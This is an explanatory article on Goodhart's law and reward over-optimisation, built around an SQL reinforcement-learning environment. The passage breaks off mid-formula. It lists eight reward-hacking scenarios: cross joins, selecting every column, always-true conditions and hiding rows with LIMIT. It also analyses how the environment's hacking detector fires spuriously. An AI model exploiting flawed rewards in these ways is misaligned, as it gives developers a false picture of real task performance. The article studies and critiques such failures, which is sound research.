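# Over-optimising an imperfect reward: the SQL environment study and other controlled tests of Goodhart's law

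## Proxy rewards and Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become a less useful guide once people pursue it as a target. The idea comes from economics, but it has become a practical problem in machine learning, where engineers train systems to raise a numerical score that usually stands in for something they cannot measure directly. Often this proxy works well enough, but sometimes the score keeps rising while the thing it stands for gets worse. Researchers have built experiments and proved theorems to find out when this happens. One of the smallest experiments is sql-rl-env, a 2026 code repository by Kartik Munjal in which an agent learns to fill in database queries under four imperfect scores. Other experiments use large language models.

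### Rewards, policies and proxies

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and feedback. The agent observes a situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. It chooses actions using its policy, which in modern systems is usually a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible action. For a chatbot, the situation is the user's message and the action is the reply. Training adjusts the policy so that actions that earned high rewards become more likely. In tasks with many steps, the goal is a high return, which is the sum of the rewards along the way, usually with less weight on later ones. Because chance affects each attempt, researchers compare policies by expected return, the average over many attempts.

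Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give the example of a household robot with three rooms to clean. Its owner values each clean room at one point, but the reward counts only the attic. Cleaning only the attic scores 1, while cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen scores 0, although the owner would prefer the second. The owner's valuation is the true objective, and the attic score is a proxy reward, the imperfect score that training raises. To see the two diverge, an experimenter needs a measure of the true objective that is not used in training.

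The robot's owner could have rewarded all three rooms, but designers of larger systems mostly lack such a simple fix. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that people's real preferences are expensive to collect, noisy and hard to observe, and that properties such as truthfulness have no simple algorithmic definition. Lambert notes in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of a textbook on training language models from human feedback, that nobody has a universally good reward function for chatbots. Developers therefore ask people to compare pairs of replies, train a second network (a reward model) to predict which reply a person would prefer, and use its output as the reward. This reward is at least two steps removed from user satisfaction, because it predicts what raters chose in a controlled setting, and the raters are not the users. In mathematics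 and programming, a checking program can replace the reward model, but if it checks only the final answer, it gives a sound derivation and a lucky guess the same score.

### Where the law comes from

Charles Goodhart joined the Bank of England in 1968 as a specialist in monetary economics. In his professional memoir *Whither Now?* (Goodhart, 1997), he recalls estimating how the public's demand for money depended on incomes and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, and the Bank used it as one argument for lifting direct controls on bank lending, since interest rates alone could control the money supply if the equation held. The reform took effect in 1971, and over the next two years lending and broad money grew far faster than the equation predicted. Goodhart attributes much of the failure to the reform itself, which led banks to compete for deposits by offering more attractive interest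 rates, while critics blamed lax monetary policy. The corresponding equation for narrow money, which the Bank had not preferred as its indicator, stayed stable. Goodhart noticed that in most developed countries, the relationship almost always broke down worst for whichever definition of money the central bank had chosen to watch.

Goodhart made this into what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia. He originally wrote that a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by someone who wants to use it for control (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*).

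Manheim and Garrabrant add that the social scientist Donald Campbell arguably stated the idea first. In a 1976 essay on evaluating social programmes, Campbell (2011) argued that the more weight an indicator carries in decisions, the more people will corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it was supposed to monitor. His police example shows both harms. Where officials judged police departments by the share of crimes solved, some departments failed to record complaints they had not solved, which made the figure inaccurate. A burglar caught in the act could also get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, perhaps including some he had not committed, which distorted the administration of justice. Campbell also cites Soviet nail factories, where a target for total weight led to the largest nails and a target for the number of items led to the smallest. He admits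 that his evidence is mostly anecdotal.

The version most people now quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is later than either. McIntyre (2000), on a Cambridge web page about the law, credits it to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was following a 1996 chapter on accountability by Keith Hoskin. *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997) is about the audit of British universities. Her sentence covers only the first of Campbell's harms, that the measure stops being informative. This can happen without any damage to the goal, and much of the confusion about Goodhart's law in machine learning comes from treating the two as the same.

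### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which the tie between a proxy and a goal can fail under optimisation.

- Regressional: whoever selects for a high score also selects for error in the score. The applicant with the best mark on a single test is probably able, and probably also had a lucky day.
- Extremal: the tie holds over the ordinary range and fails outside it. A wind gauge may read too low in winds beyond its design limits, so a link between measured wind and damage that held in normal weather fails in a severe storm.
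- Causal: someone acts on the measure without acting on what it measures. A teacher who alters the marks raises them, and nobody has learnt anything.
- Adversarial: other people, with aims of their own, respond to the measure. In a school experiment in Texarkana that Campbell describes, outside contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught the answers to items on the final test.

Several of these effects can operate at once. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, an online reply to Garrabrant's first version of the list, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that the regressional effect is not what the original law was about. The second point seems right historically. Goodhart's equation failed after the banks changed their behaviour, whereas the regressional effect exists in any noisy measure before anybody reacts to it. Manheim and Garrabrant concede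 that their categories do not match the original discussions. The regressional category is still worth keeping for the study of trained systems, because no designer with an inexact measure can avoid the effect, which makes it the baseline for judging anything worse.

### What counts as over-optimisation

Let P(π) be the expected proxy reward of a policy π, and T(π) its expected true reward. Take the policy at two stages of training, π₁ earlier and π₂ later. Over-optimisation has occurred between them if

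P(π₂) > P(π₁) and T(π₂) < T(π₁).

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use the word in this sense, to mean optimisation that continues until it hinders the true objective. Skalse and colleagues use the same pair of inequalities to define a different term. They call a proxy and a true reward "hackable" if at least one pair of policies in a given set satisfies the inequalities, whether or not training would ever lead from one policy to the other. The attic reward is therefore hackable, even if a particular robot trains on it without ever getting worse at cleaning.

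A stall occurs when the proxy reward rises but the true reward stays the same. Skalse and colleagues do not count a pair of policies that differ in this way as evidence of hackability. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) similarly distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. A stall wastes some computing time, but a decline in the true reward means that an earlier version of the system was better than the final one, and the developer cannot tell from the proxy which version that was.

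"Reward hacking" is the looser and more popular term for any case in which a system scores well by exploiting a flaw in the proxy, as when a boat in a racing game circles to collect power-ups instead of following the course. Skalse and colleagues tie the term to poor performance on the true reward, while Wang and colleagues also include behaviour that merely bypasses the intended goal. The wider sense is more useful here. Under it, performance on the true reward may decline, stall or even improve somewhat during reward hacking.

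A gap between the proxy and true scores is not evidence of over-optimisation. If a proxy overrates every policy by ten points, each gain in the proxy is an equal gain in the true reward, so training on either works equally well. With reward models, the raw gap is meaningless because adding a constant to every score doesn't change which reply scores higher. Gao and colleagues therefore shift each reward model's scores so that the starting policy averages zero, and look at how the scores change from there.

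Over-optimisation also differs from overfitting, although the curves look alike. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples, so it does well on those and badly on new ones under the same measure. In over-optimisation, as Lambert explains, the model really does get better at the proxy, but the proxy is flawed. Fresh test questions will therefore expose overfitting, but they will expose over-optimisation only if the developer marks them with a different measure. The two problems can be connected, since a reward model that has overfitted its own training data will be a worse proxy for any policy that trains against it.

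### Optimisation pressure and KL divergence

How far a proxy can mislead depends on how hard the system pursues it, which is what researchers mean by optimisation pressure. They gauge it by the number of training steps, by the number of candidate answers among which a search picks the best, or by how far the policy has moved from its starting point. For the last of these the usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Write π₀ for the starting policy and π for the trained one. Then

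KL(π ‖ π₀) = the average, over outputs y drawn from π, of log [π(y) / π₀(y)].

The KL divergence compares the trained policy with the starting policy. For each output the trained policy generates, we divide its probability under the trained policy by its probability under the starting policy. The divergence is the average of the logarithms of these ratios, and it is zero when the two policies are identical. If the starting policy gave some reply one time in a hundred and the trained policy gives it every time, the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6 with natural logarithms. Developers often subtract a multiple of the divergence from the reward during training to keep the policy near its starting point.

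KL divergence is useful for tracking a single optimisation method, but it is a poor way to compare different methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. A policy can also drift in ways that increase the divergence without affecting either the proxy or the true reward, while a small, well-targeted change can alter its behaviour a great deal.

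### An imperfect proxy that does no harm

Suppose every item in a large pool has a true value V, but the only available score is S = V + N, where N is random error. Let V and N be independent, each with a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero and the same variance. If someone picks an item because of its high score s, what true value should they expect it to have?

The expected true value is s/2, because value and error have the same distribution and contribute equally, on average, to the score s. When their variances differ, the true value's expected share of the score is Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(N)), as Gao and colleagues show in a slightly more general form. If the error has nine times the variance of the true value, the expected true value is a tenth of the score.

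Stronger optimisation widens the gap between the proxy reward and the true reward. The table applies the rule to best-of-n selection, with both variances set to 1. The KL column uses the method's exact formula, log n − (n − 1)/n.

| Candidates (n) | KL divergence | Expected score of the winner | Expected true value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
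| 100 | 3.6 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

The gap widens at every step, but the chosen item also improves each time, so this does not meet the definition of over-optimisation or even of a stall. Half of the selection effort is wasted on luck, and the other half improves the choice.

Goodhart's law still holds in Strathern's wording. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) prove that when true value and error are both normally distributed, the correlation between score and true value among items scoring above a threshold falls towards zero as the threshold rises. The score becomes nearly useless for ranking those items against each other, but their average true value keeps rising without limit, provided (in the paper's version) that the true value varies more than the error. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this combination the benign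 form of the law.

Their proviso matters because they also allow value and error to be correlated. If the error has twice the standard deviation of the true value and a correlation of −0.75 with it, the score overrates bad items most, and an item with score s has an expected true value of −s/4. Selecting for higher scores then lowers the expected true value from the first step, and anyone who checked the score against a sample of true values before optimising would see that the two were negatively related. As long as value and error are jointly normal, expected true value is a straight-line function of the score, so it cannot rise and then fall as the score increases.

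Something else must therefore cause the true reward to rise and then fall. Gao and colleagues, who measured this curve in language models, conclude that either another of the four mechanisms is responsible or the errors in their proxies break the simple model's assumptions. Heavy-tailed errors, which are occasionally enormous, would break them.

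## How the SQL environment works and what its four rewards measure

### A short introduction to SQL

Shops, hospitals and banks keep much of their data in relational databases, which arrange it in tables. In a shop's products table, each row describes one product and each column holds one kind of fact, such as the name or the price. SQL is the standard language for retrieving such data. This query lists the products that cost more than 50:

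```sql
SELECT name
FROM products
WHERE price > 50
```

`FROM` names the table, `WHERE` keeps only the rows that meet a condition, and `SELECT` picks the columns to show, with `SELECT *` showing all of them. The result is also a table, here with a single column of names. If the programmer had typed 5 instead of 50, the database would have returned a longer list without any warning. Software that turns English questions into SQL therefore needs an outside check on its answers.

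A query can also join two tables. According to the documentation of SQLite, the database engine in Munjal's study, a join starts from every possible pairing of their rows, so 200 orders and 50 customers make 10,000 pairs. A join condition, such as requiring the same customer number in both tables, then keeps only the 200 pairs in which the order belongs to the customer. If the programmer forgets the condition, the query returns all 10,000 pairs.

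### Building a query by filling slots

Munjal (2026), in *sql-rl-env*, trains an agent to write queries for a small online shop. The repository has no accompanying paper and no known replication. The shop's database has four tables with 20 columns in total: customers (50 rows), products (20), orders (200) and order items (600). Each question has a hand-written reference query, whose text and results serve as the answer key.

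The agent builds its query by filling in a template one slot at a time. Each slot belongs to a phase, such as choosing the columns, the table or the column for the condition. For the query above, the five choices would be `name`, `products`, `price`, `>` and `50`. The agent never has more than 32 options, and a mask removes those that make no sense at that point. Only real tables and columns are available, join keys must fit the tables already chosen, and a condition must suit the type of data in its column.

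At each step the agent receives 1,121 numbers, which describe the database's columns, the words of the question, the slots already filled and the current phase. The question's encoding records which words occur but not their order. "Customers without orders" and "orders without customers" therefore produce identical input, so the agent cannot learn to tell them apart under any reward.

*SQLNet* (2017) also used slots, in a fixed "sketch" of a query with gaps for column names, comparison operators and values. *Seq2SQL* (Zhong, Xiong and Socher, 2017) split the query into three parts to reduce the number of possible outputs. *QueryGym* (Ananthakrishnan, Kokel and colleagues, 2026), a more recent environment for language models, has agents build queries from explicit operations such as filter and join.

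Munjal prefers slots to free text partly because masks are practical when each step offers a short list of options. Slots also make an exploit easier to interpret, since it appears as a specific choice in one slot. Finally, they keep the abilities of language models out of the study. The agent starts with no knowledge of English or SQL, so whatever it learns comes from the reward.

Munjal also intended the masks to rule out malformed queries, so that every exploit would be a valid query with the wrong meaning. They only partly succeed. Munjal reports that most randomly assembled queries still fail with an error when run, presumably because choices that are valid individually can conflict.

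### The five tasks

The tasks increase in difficulty, and the harder ones need more choices. The questions in this table are illustrations.

| Task | SQL construct | Illustrative question | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Simple SELECT | `WHERE` | Which products cost more than 50? | 5 |
| 2. Aggregation | `GROUP BY`, `HAVING`, `ORDER BY` | Which categories have more than three products, largest first? | 8 |
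| 3. Inner join | Two tables and a join key | Which customer placed each order? | 8 |
| 4. IN subquery | One query inside another | Which customers have placed an order worth over 100? | 10 |
| 5. Window function | `RANK` or `ROW_NUMBER`, `PARTITION BY` | How does each product's price rank within its category? | 9 |

In the second task, `GROUP BY` collects rows into groups, `HAVING` discards some of the groups and `ORDER BY` sorts the rest. A window function also calculates over groups of rows, but it keeps every row in the result. The *Window Functions* page in the manual for PostgreSQL, another database system, has an example that ranks ten employees by salary within their departments and lists all ten, each with a rank beside the salary.

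### Learning from one reward at the end

The agent receives no reward until the query is complete. Munjal reasons that the parts of a query depend on each other, so scoring them one by one would be artificial. The environment also doesn't discount later rewards, because that would put longer tasks at a disadvantage.

The learning rule is REINFORCE, one of the simplest in reinforcement learning. After each attempt it changes the parameters θ of the policy network as follows:

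θ ← θ + α (R − b) Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here R is the reward for the finished query, and b is a baseline, a second network's estimate of the expected reward. The last term is the direction to move the parameters to make each choice aₜ more likely in the situation sₜ where the agent made it, and α sets the step size. Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book, classifies REINFORCE as a policy-gradient method with a Monte Carlo estimate, meaning it relies on sampled attempts instead of averaging over all possible ones.

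The rule treats all the choices in an attempt alike. If a five-choice query earns 0.48 when the baseline is 0.15, all five choices become more likely, even if two of them were mistakes. The useful choices can become more likely than the mistakes only over many attempts, in which the same choices occur in different combinations.

This makes learning noisy, which Munjal sees as an advantage. The usual alternative, PPO, limits how far each update can move the policy, and Munjal thinks this would hide the failures the project is meant to study. The argument is not very convincing, because noise also causes failures unrelated to the reward, and PPO does not prevent reward hacking. Munjal reports that a language model trained with PPO in a companion project was strongly biased towards wordy answers.

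### The four rewards

Munjal defines four scores for a finished query:

- Exact match is 1 if the text of the query equals the reference after some tidying of harmless differences, and 0 otherwise.
- Execution match compares results. A query scores 1 if it returns the same rows as the reference, 0.5 if the two sets of rows partly overlap, 0 if it runs without a match and −0.1 if it fails with an error. The measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of rows in both results divided by the number in either.
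- Partial credit runs from 0 to 1 and compares the query with the reference component by component.
- The composite reward is 0.50 × execution match + 0.30 × partial credit + 0.15 × exact match − 0.05 × an efficiency penalty, which depends on the number of rows.

The composite is the main training signal. An agent that starts at random almost never writes a query that matches exactly, so it would learn almost nothing from an exact-match reward. Partial credit distinguishes a poor attempt from a slightly better one. *Seq2SQL* used a harsher scheme that gave −2 for an invalid query, −1 for a wrong result and +1 for a correct one, with no partial credit.

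Munjal gives the composite reward a range of −0.1 to 1, but a perfect query earns only 0.95, the sum of the positive weights. More seriously, a query that fails to run loses only 0.05, half of the 0.1 penalty, and still receives partial credit. An extra 0.17 of partial credit offsets that loss, so the agent can earn a positive reward for a query that resembles the reference but never runs.

### Four answers to one question

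In this example, the question is "Which products cost more than 50?" and the reference is the query at the start of this section. The products table has four columns (number, name, category and price), prices are whole numbers, and 12 of the 20 products cost more than 50. These are assumptions, as are some details of the scoring, so the figures are illustrative. Execution match compares whole rows. Partial credit averages three components: the table, the Jaccard overlap of the columns, and the condition, which scores a third each for the right column, operator and value. The efficiency penalty is zero.

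| Query | Exact | Execution | Partial credit | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `SELECT name FROM products WHERE price > 50` | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| `SELECT name FROM products WHERE price >= 51` | 0 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| `SELECT * FROM products WHERE price > 50` | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.23 |
| `SELECT name FROM products WHERE price >= 0` | 0 | 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.48 |

The second query is as correct as the first, since a whole-number price above 50 is at least 51, but exact match gives it no reward.

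The third query finds the right 12 products but also shows their numbers, categories and prices, which a shopkeeper could ignore. The last query has a condition that filters nothing, so it returns all 20 products, including eight that are too cheap. Most people would prefer the third query, but its composite reward is less than half that of the last. It scores zero on execution match because no four-column row equals a one-column row. *SQLMorph* (2026) criticises all-or-nothing execution scores for penalising harmless extra columns as severely as real errors, and Munjal's half mark makes the problem worse here by rewarding the real error. The ranking depends on the assumption that the comparison uses whole rows. If it ignored extra columns, the third query would earn about 0.73.

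The half mark is also crude, because a query that missed one of the 12 products would score 0.5, the same as the query that returns the whole table.

A query with a missing or useless condition can even get full marks. *Taming SQL Complexity* (Zeng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a query for sales staff who earn more than $50,000 that leaves out the salary condition. It still returns the right rows if everyone in the sales department happens to earn more than that. In the shop, `price >= 0` would score 1 on execution match if all 20 products cost more than 50. Such coincidences are more likely in a small database.

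### Which reward could stand for the true objective

The true objective is a query that answers the question whatever data the shop has. As Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020) explain in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, a query that matches the text of a correct reference has the right meaning, but a query can also have the right meaning without matching, so exact match is too strict. A query with the right meaning returns the right rows on any database, but one with the wrong meaning can also return the right rows on a particular database, so execution match on one database is too loose.

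Pei, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *ROSE*, had experts judge 585 queries written by text-to-SQL systems and compared their verdicts with automatic scores. The published agreement statistics imply that exact match accepted only four of the 426 queries the experts considered correct. Execution match accepted 171 of them, along with three of the 159 incorrect ones. Exact match scored 0.5% and execution match 25.6% on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 100% means perfect agreement. Execution match is therefore far from a neutral standard, although the sample probably contains an unusual number of disputed cases. Only 30% of its queries passed execution match, while similar systems pass on about half or more of the questions in one of the benchmarks it draws on.

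How often it accepts wrong queries is harder to measure. Zhong, Yu and Klein made small automatic changes to reference queries, such as replacing `>=` with `>`, and found that about 5% of the altered queries went undetected when tested on a single database. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) later found a rate of about 7%. The rate could be higher for a trained agent, because training favours whatever scores well, including wrong queries that pass by coincidence.

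Zhong, Yu and Klein address this by running each query on several databases, which they choose from 1,000 random ones to expose such changes. This helps, but a query can pass on every database and still not answer the question. Liu and colleagues asked two SQL experts to judge the answers of two models, and the experts rejected 15% and 18% of the answers that had passed on every database. Where the two experts agreed with each other, the single-database and multi-database checks matched their judgment on only 74–80% of answers. Ambiguous questions and faulty reference queries explain part of this disagreement.

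In Munjal's study, a full execution match (a score of 1, not 0.5) is the best available stand-in for the true objective. Partial credit measures only resemblance, and exact match cannot separate better agents from worse ones because every agent Munjal tested scored zero on it. However, execution match also has the largest weight in the composite, so it is not an independent measure. A rise in the composite while execution match stayed flat would still be informative, but an agent that learnt to exploit coincidences in the shop's rows would raise both. Running the finished queries on a second database with different rows would catch many such cases.

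### Eight ways to exploit the rewards

Munjal lists eight "hacking scenarios", each with a statistical sign to watch for, and reports evidence of five in training.

| Scenario | Reward | What happens | Reported in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1.1 | Exact match | A join without a condition passes as the reference | No |
| H1.2 | Exact match | `SELECT *` replaces the right columns | No |
| H2.1 | Execution match | A very large result overlaps with the right rows | Partly |
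| H2.2 | Execution match | Failing queries all score alike, and learning stalls | Partly |
| H3.1 | Partial credit | The query selects many columns to include the right ones | Yes |
| H3.2 | Partial credit | The query uses a condition that is always true, such as `>= 0` | Yes, on weak evidence |
| H4.1 | Composite | Partial credit makes up for wrong results | Yes |
| H4.2 | Composite | `LIMIT` hides a large result from the efficiency penalty | No |

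All the reported runs trained on the composite reward, so they provide evidence about the effect of the first three rewards as components but don't show what an agent would do if trained on one of them alone.

H1.1 relies on a flaw in the step that tidies the queries before their texts are compared. This step removes differences in the short names given to tables, which might let a join that is missing its condition match a correct one. Joining orders to customers this way would return 10,000 rows instead of 200. Neither exploit of exact match earned any reward in Munjal's evaluations, where the exact-match score was always zero.

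Returning most of a table is likely to include some of the right rows, which is why the last query in the example got half a mark. Munjal sees this partly in Task 1, where the agent drifted towards returning everything. H2.2 describes a failure of learning rather than reward hacking, because the agent gains nothing from it. If nearly every attempt fails and scores −0.1, REINFORCE has almost no better attempts to reinforce.

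Selecting too many columns can be a sensible strategy for an agent that does not understand the question. Suppose the reference shows two of a table's four columns. Picking two columns at random gives an average Jaccard score of 0.39, while selecting all four always gives 0.5. Munjal anticipated this exploit and wrote a software test for it, but reports that the share of columns selected still rose during training on several tasks.

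The evidence for the always-true condition is much weaker. Munjal infers it from Tasks 2 and 4, where the agent's conditions lost their variety. But in Task 2 the agent left out `WHERE`, and in Task 4 it settled on `IN`. Both choices fit what the tasks require, and neither is an always-true condition like `price >= 0`.

Munjal also built in a defence against H4.2. `LIMIT` caps the number of rows a query returns, so it could shrink a penalty based on row count without reducing the database's work. To prevent this, the program counts the rows before the cap applies. H4.1 has no such defence because it follows from the reward weights. In the example, a query earned 0.23 without returning any matching rows. Munjal reports this exploit in runs that gave partial credit more weight, where the composite reward rose but execution match barely changed.

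## What the SQL environment's experiments show

### A small rise in reward

Munjal trained a REINFORCE agent on each of the five tasks for 1,500 episodes, where one episode is one attempt at a query. The training signal was the composite reward. The table gives this reward early in training and at the end, along with its range over eight readings.

| Task | Episode 100 | Range | Episode 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
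| 1. Simple SELECT | 0.149 | 0.149–0.177 | 0.177 |
| 2. Aggregation | 0.071 | 0.071–0.106 | 0.073 |
| 3. Inner join | 0.137 | 0.137–0.181 | 0.181 |
| 4. IN subquery | 0.194 | 0.182–0.210 | 0.210 |
| 5. Window function | 0.120 | 0.120–0.137 | 0.133 |

Every task ended above its starting point, but the gains are tiny compared with the 0.95 reward for a perfect query. The Task 4 readings fell from 0.194 to 0.182, rose to 0.210, fell to 0.184 and ended at 0.210, although Munjal describes the improvement as monotonic.

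Luck could explain some of these gains. Munjal reports one curve per task, without error bars. For a separate experiment, Munjal trained a second agent on Task 3 from scratch, and at episode 300 it scored 0.157, compared with 0.173 for the first. That difference of 0.016 is as large as the whole gain on Task 4. Even a few runs per method may not be enough to rank methods. *CRAX* (2026), a set of benchmark tasks for safe reinforcement learning, used three, and the confidence bands still overlapped for most of training, leaving the ranking unclear.

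### Queries that run and queries that are right

Munjal compared the trained agents with two that do not learn. One chooses at random, and the other follows hand-written rules that link keywords in the question to choices in the template. Each cell below lists the results for the random, rule-based and trained agents, in that order.

| Task | Composite reward | Execution match | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
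| 1 | 0.147 / 0.187 / 0.165 | −0.057 / 0.000 / −0.032 | 0.589 / 0.639 / 0.610 |
| 2 | 0.073 / 0.105 / 0.085 | −0.033 / 0.000 / −0.025 | 0.306 / 0.349 / 0.332 |
| 3 | 0.138 / 0.203 / 0.182 | −0.090 / 0.000 / −0.038 | 0.610 / 0.689 / 0.677 |
| 4 | 0.184 / 0.304 / 0.203 | −0.080 / 0.203 / −0.037 | 0.749 / 0.694 / 0.741 |
| 5 | 0.121 / 0.132 / 0.141 | −0.047 / 0.000 / −0.030 | 0.490 / 0.467 / 0.529 |

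The table omits exact match, which was always zero.

The trained agent's average execution match is slightly below zero throughout, but slightly above the random agent's. Failed queries score −0.1 each, and no other queries score below zero. The trained agent's average of −0.032 on Task 1 therefore means that at least 32% of its queries failed, compared with at least 57% of the random agent's. On Task 3, at least 38% of the trained agent's queries failed, compared with at least 90% of the random agent's.

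The same arithmetic limits how many queries could have been correct. If a share c of the queries on Task 1 earned the full mark of 1 and the rest failed, scoring −0.1 each, the average would be c − 0.1(1 − c), which equals −0.032 when c is about 6%. Any other mixture with that average contains fewer correct queries. The limit is below 7% on all five tasks, and the real share is probably much lower, since many of the remaining queries ran.

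The agent seems to have learnt to write queries that run, but there is no sign that it learnt to write correct ones. Avoiding failures accounts for about two thirds of its lead over the random agent on the composite reward in Task 1. It accounts for the whole lead in Task 4, because partial credit was slightly lower after training.

The runs stalled, with the proxy reward rising a little and no evidence that the share of correct answers changed. Execution match was never worse than the random agent's, so no decline was measured either. A decline during training could have gone unnoticed, because the published learning curves show only the composite reward. These runs stopped well short of the breaking point in Munjal's description of the project's subject, "optimizing an imperfect reward until it breaks".

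Munjal concedes that exact match, stuck at zero, could neither guide learning nor verify answers. Nair, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Blindness*, give this a general form. They define a reward's sensitivity to a type of error as

|E[R | error present] − E[R | error absent]|,

the difference in average reward between queries with the error and queries without it. If the difference is zero, they prove, policy-gradient training has no systematic tendency to remove the error. Its frequency can still drift by chance or because it goes together with something the reward does detect. A score that is zero for every query has no sensitivity to any error, so exact match contributed nothing to the composite reward in these runs.

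Execution scores also have gaps. An unnecessary join that leaves the result unchanged is not penalised. In a simulation by Nair and colleagues, such errors were still at their initial rate of 20% after 2,000 training steps, while errors in the conditions, which usually changed the result, fell to 0.4%. A query that runs but returns none of the right rows scores zero on execution match, whether it has one mistake or five. Munjal's agent almost never got a row right, so the score did little more than separate queries that ran from queries that didn't.

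### Where the scores disagree

On Task 4, the three agents rank in opposite orders on partial credit and execution match. The random agent has the highest partial credit (0.749) and the lowest execution match (−0.080), while the rule-based agent has the lowest partial credit (0.694) and the highest execution match (0.203). If execution match is treated as the true reward, partial credit is "hackable" in the sense of Skalse and colleagues, because replacing the rule-based agent with the random one would raise the proxy and lower the true reward.

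The rule-based agent still scores higher on the composite reward, 0.304 to 0.184, because execution match carries more weight. The order would reverse only if partial credit had more than about five times the weight of execution match. The highest ratio Munjal tried was 1.7.

Task 5 is the only task on which the trained agent beat both of the others on the composite reward. Munjal calls it the benchmark's clearest positive learning result, but cautions that the advantage is modest and mostly in partial credit. That caution is justified, because the rule-based agent did better on execution match (0.000 against −0.030), so the agent whose queries failed more often got the higher composite reward. But the margin on the composite reward was only 0.009, which is weak evidence that training taught the agent to exploit the reward.

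On the other four tasks, the hand-written rules beat the trained agent. Munjal blames both the crude encoding of the question and the noisy learning method, which seems fair. The agent's weak performance limits what the runs can show about over-optimisation, because an agent that cannot outperform keyword rules is not optimising its reward very hard.

### Changing the weights

More weight on execution match might have helped if the agent was collecting partial credit instead of producing correct results. Munjal tested this on Tasks 2 and 5, training for 600 episodes under each of three sets of weights. On Task 2, the final composite reward was 0.077 with the usual weights, 0.038 with more weight on execution match and 0.151 with more weight on partial credit. Execution match was between −0.034 and −0.032 under all three.

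The composite reward seems to have halved in one case and doubled in another, but the agent's behaviour need not have changed at all. Take the execution match that Munjal reports for each run, assume partial credit of 0.32 throughout, and ignore the small efficiency penalty. With the usual weights the composite reward should be

0.50 × (−0.034) + 0.30 × 0.32 = 0.079.

The table repeats the calculation for the other weights. The last column applies each set of weights to the random agent's scores.

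| Weights: execution / partial / exact | Reported | Calculated with partial credit at 0.32 | Random agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 / 0.30 / 0.15 | 0.077 | 0.079 | 0.075 |
| 0.70 / 0.20 / 0.05 | 0.038 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| 0.30 / 0.50 / 0.15 | 0.151 | 0.150 | 0.143 |

The calculation comes within 0.004 of every reported figure. In Task 5, which follows the same pattern, partial credit of 0.50 and execution match of −0.040 give 0.130, 0.072 and 0.238, compared with reported values of 0.130, 0.071 and 0.242.

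Munjal rightly warns readers not to mistake the higher scores for better policies, and calls the flat execution match a "design red flag". Munjal's explanation is that the agent had settled into a local optimum, where good partial credit makes up for wrong results (scenario H4.1). The numbers do not support this. An agent in such an optimum should have high partial credit, especially when partial credit has the largest weight. On Task 2 it was about 0.32 out of 1, close to the random agent's 0.306. After 600 episodes the agent had barely learnt to earn partial credit, let alone exploit it, and the scores rose because the scoring formula changed.

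### The hacking detector

Munjal also wrote a program that watches for reward hacking during training. It calculates three statistics from the agent's recent queries:

- Row counts. The program sorts queries by how many rows they return (0, 1–5, 6–20, 21–100, or more) and compares the last 50 episodes with the first 100. The signal fires when the KL divergence between the two distributions exceeds 0.5.
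- Operators. The program measures the variety of comparison operators in `WHERE` conditions by their Shannon entropy, which is zero when every query uses the same one and highest when all are equally common. A query without a condition counts as using the operator "none". The signal fires when a single operator has taken over.
- Column coverage. The program calculates the Spearman rank correlation between the episode number and the share of columns selected, over the last 50 episodes. The correlation is 1 if coverage rises at every step and about zero if there is no trend. The signal fires above 0.4.

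An alert requires at least two of the three signals at once. Munjal chose this rule because a single signal can fire by accident, while waiting for all three would miss real cases.

The detector raised its first alert at episode 100 on Tasks 2 and 4, at episode 500 on Task 1 and at episode 1,500 on Task 5, and it raised none on Task 3. Munjal concludes that a task's structure affects how easily an agent can hack it, and that joins make hacking harder because they force the agent to vary its choices.

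Tasks 2 and 4 have a simpler explanation. The agent never uses `WHERE` on one and always uses `IN` on the other, which suits those tasks, so the operator signal would fire even for an agent that answered every question perfectly. Most queries for Task 5 also have no `WHERE`. On such tasks the operator signal is always on, so either of the other two signals is enough to satisfy the two-of-three rule. Task 3 has varied conditions, which keep the operator signal off. The difference between the tasks may therefore reflect how the detector works rather than how vulnerable the tasks are.

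The other two signals can also fire too easily. Suppose 4% of an agent's queries return between one and five rows, and four of the first 100 do so. Even if the agent's behaviour never changes, there is about a 13% chance that none of its next 50 queries will fall in that range. Munjal's formula replaces the zero with a tiny number, so this one empty category raises the KL divergence to about 0.66, above the threshold.

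The column signal has a stranger problem. Munjal gives the textbook shortcut for the Spearman correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)),

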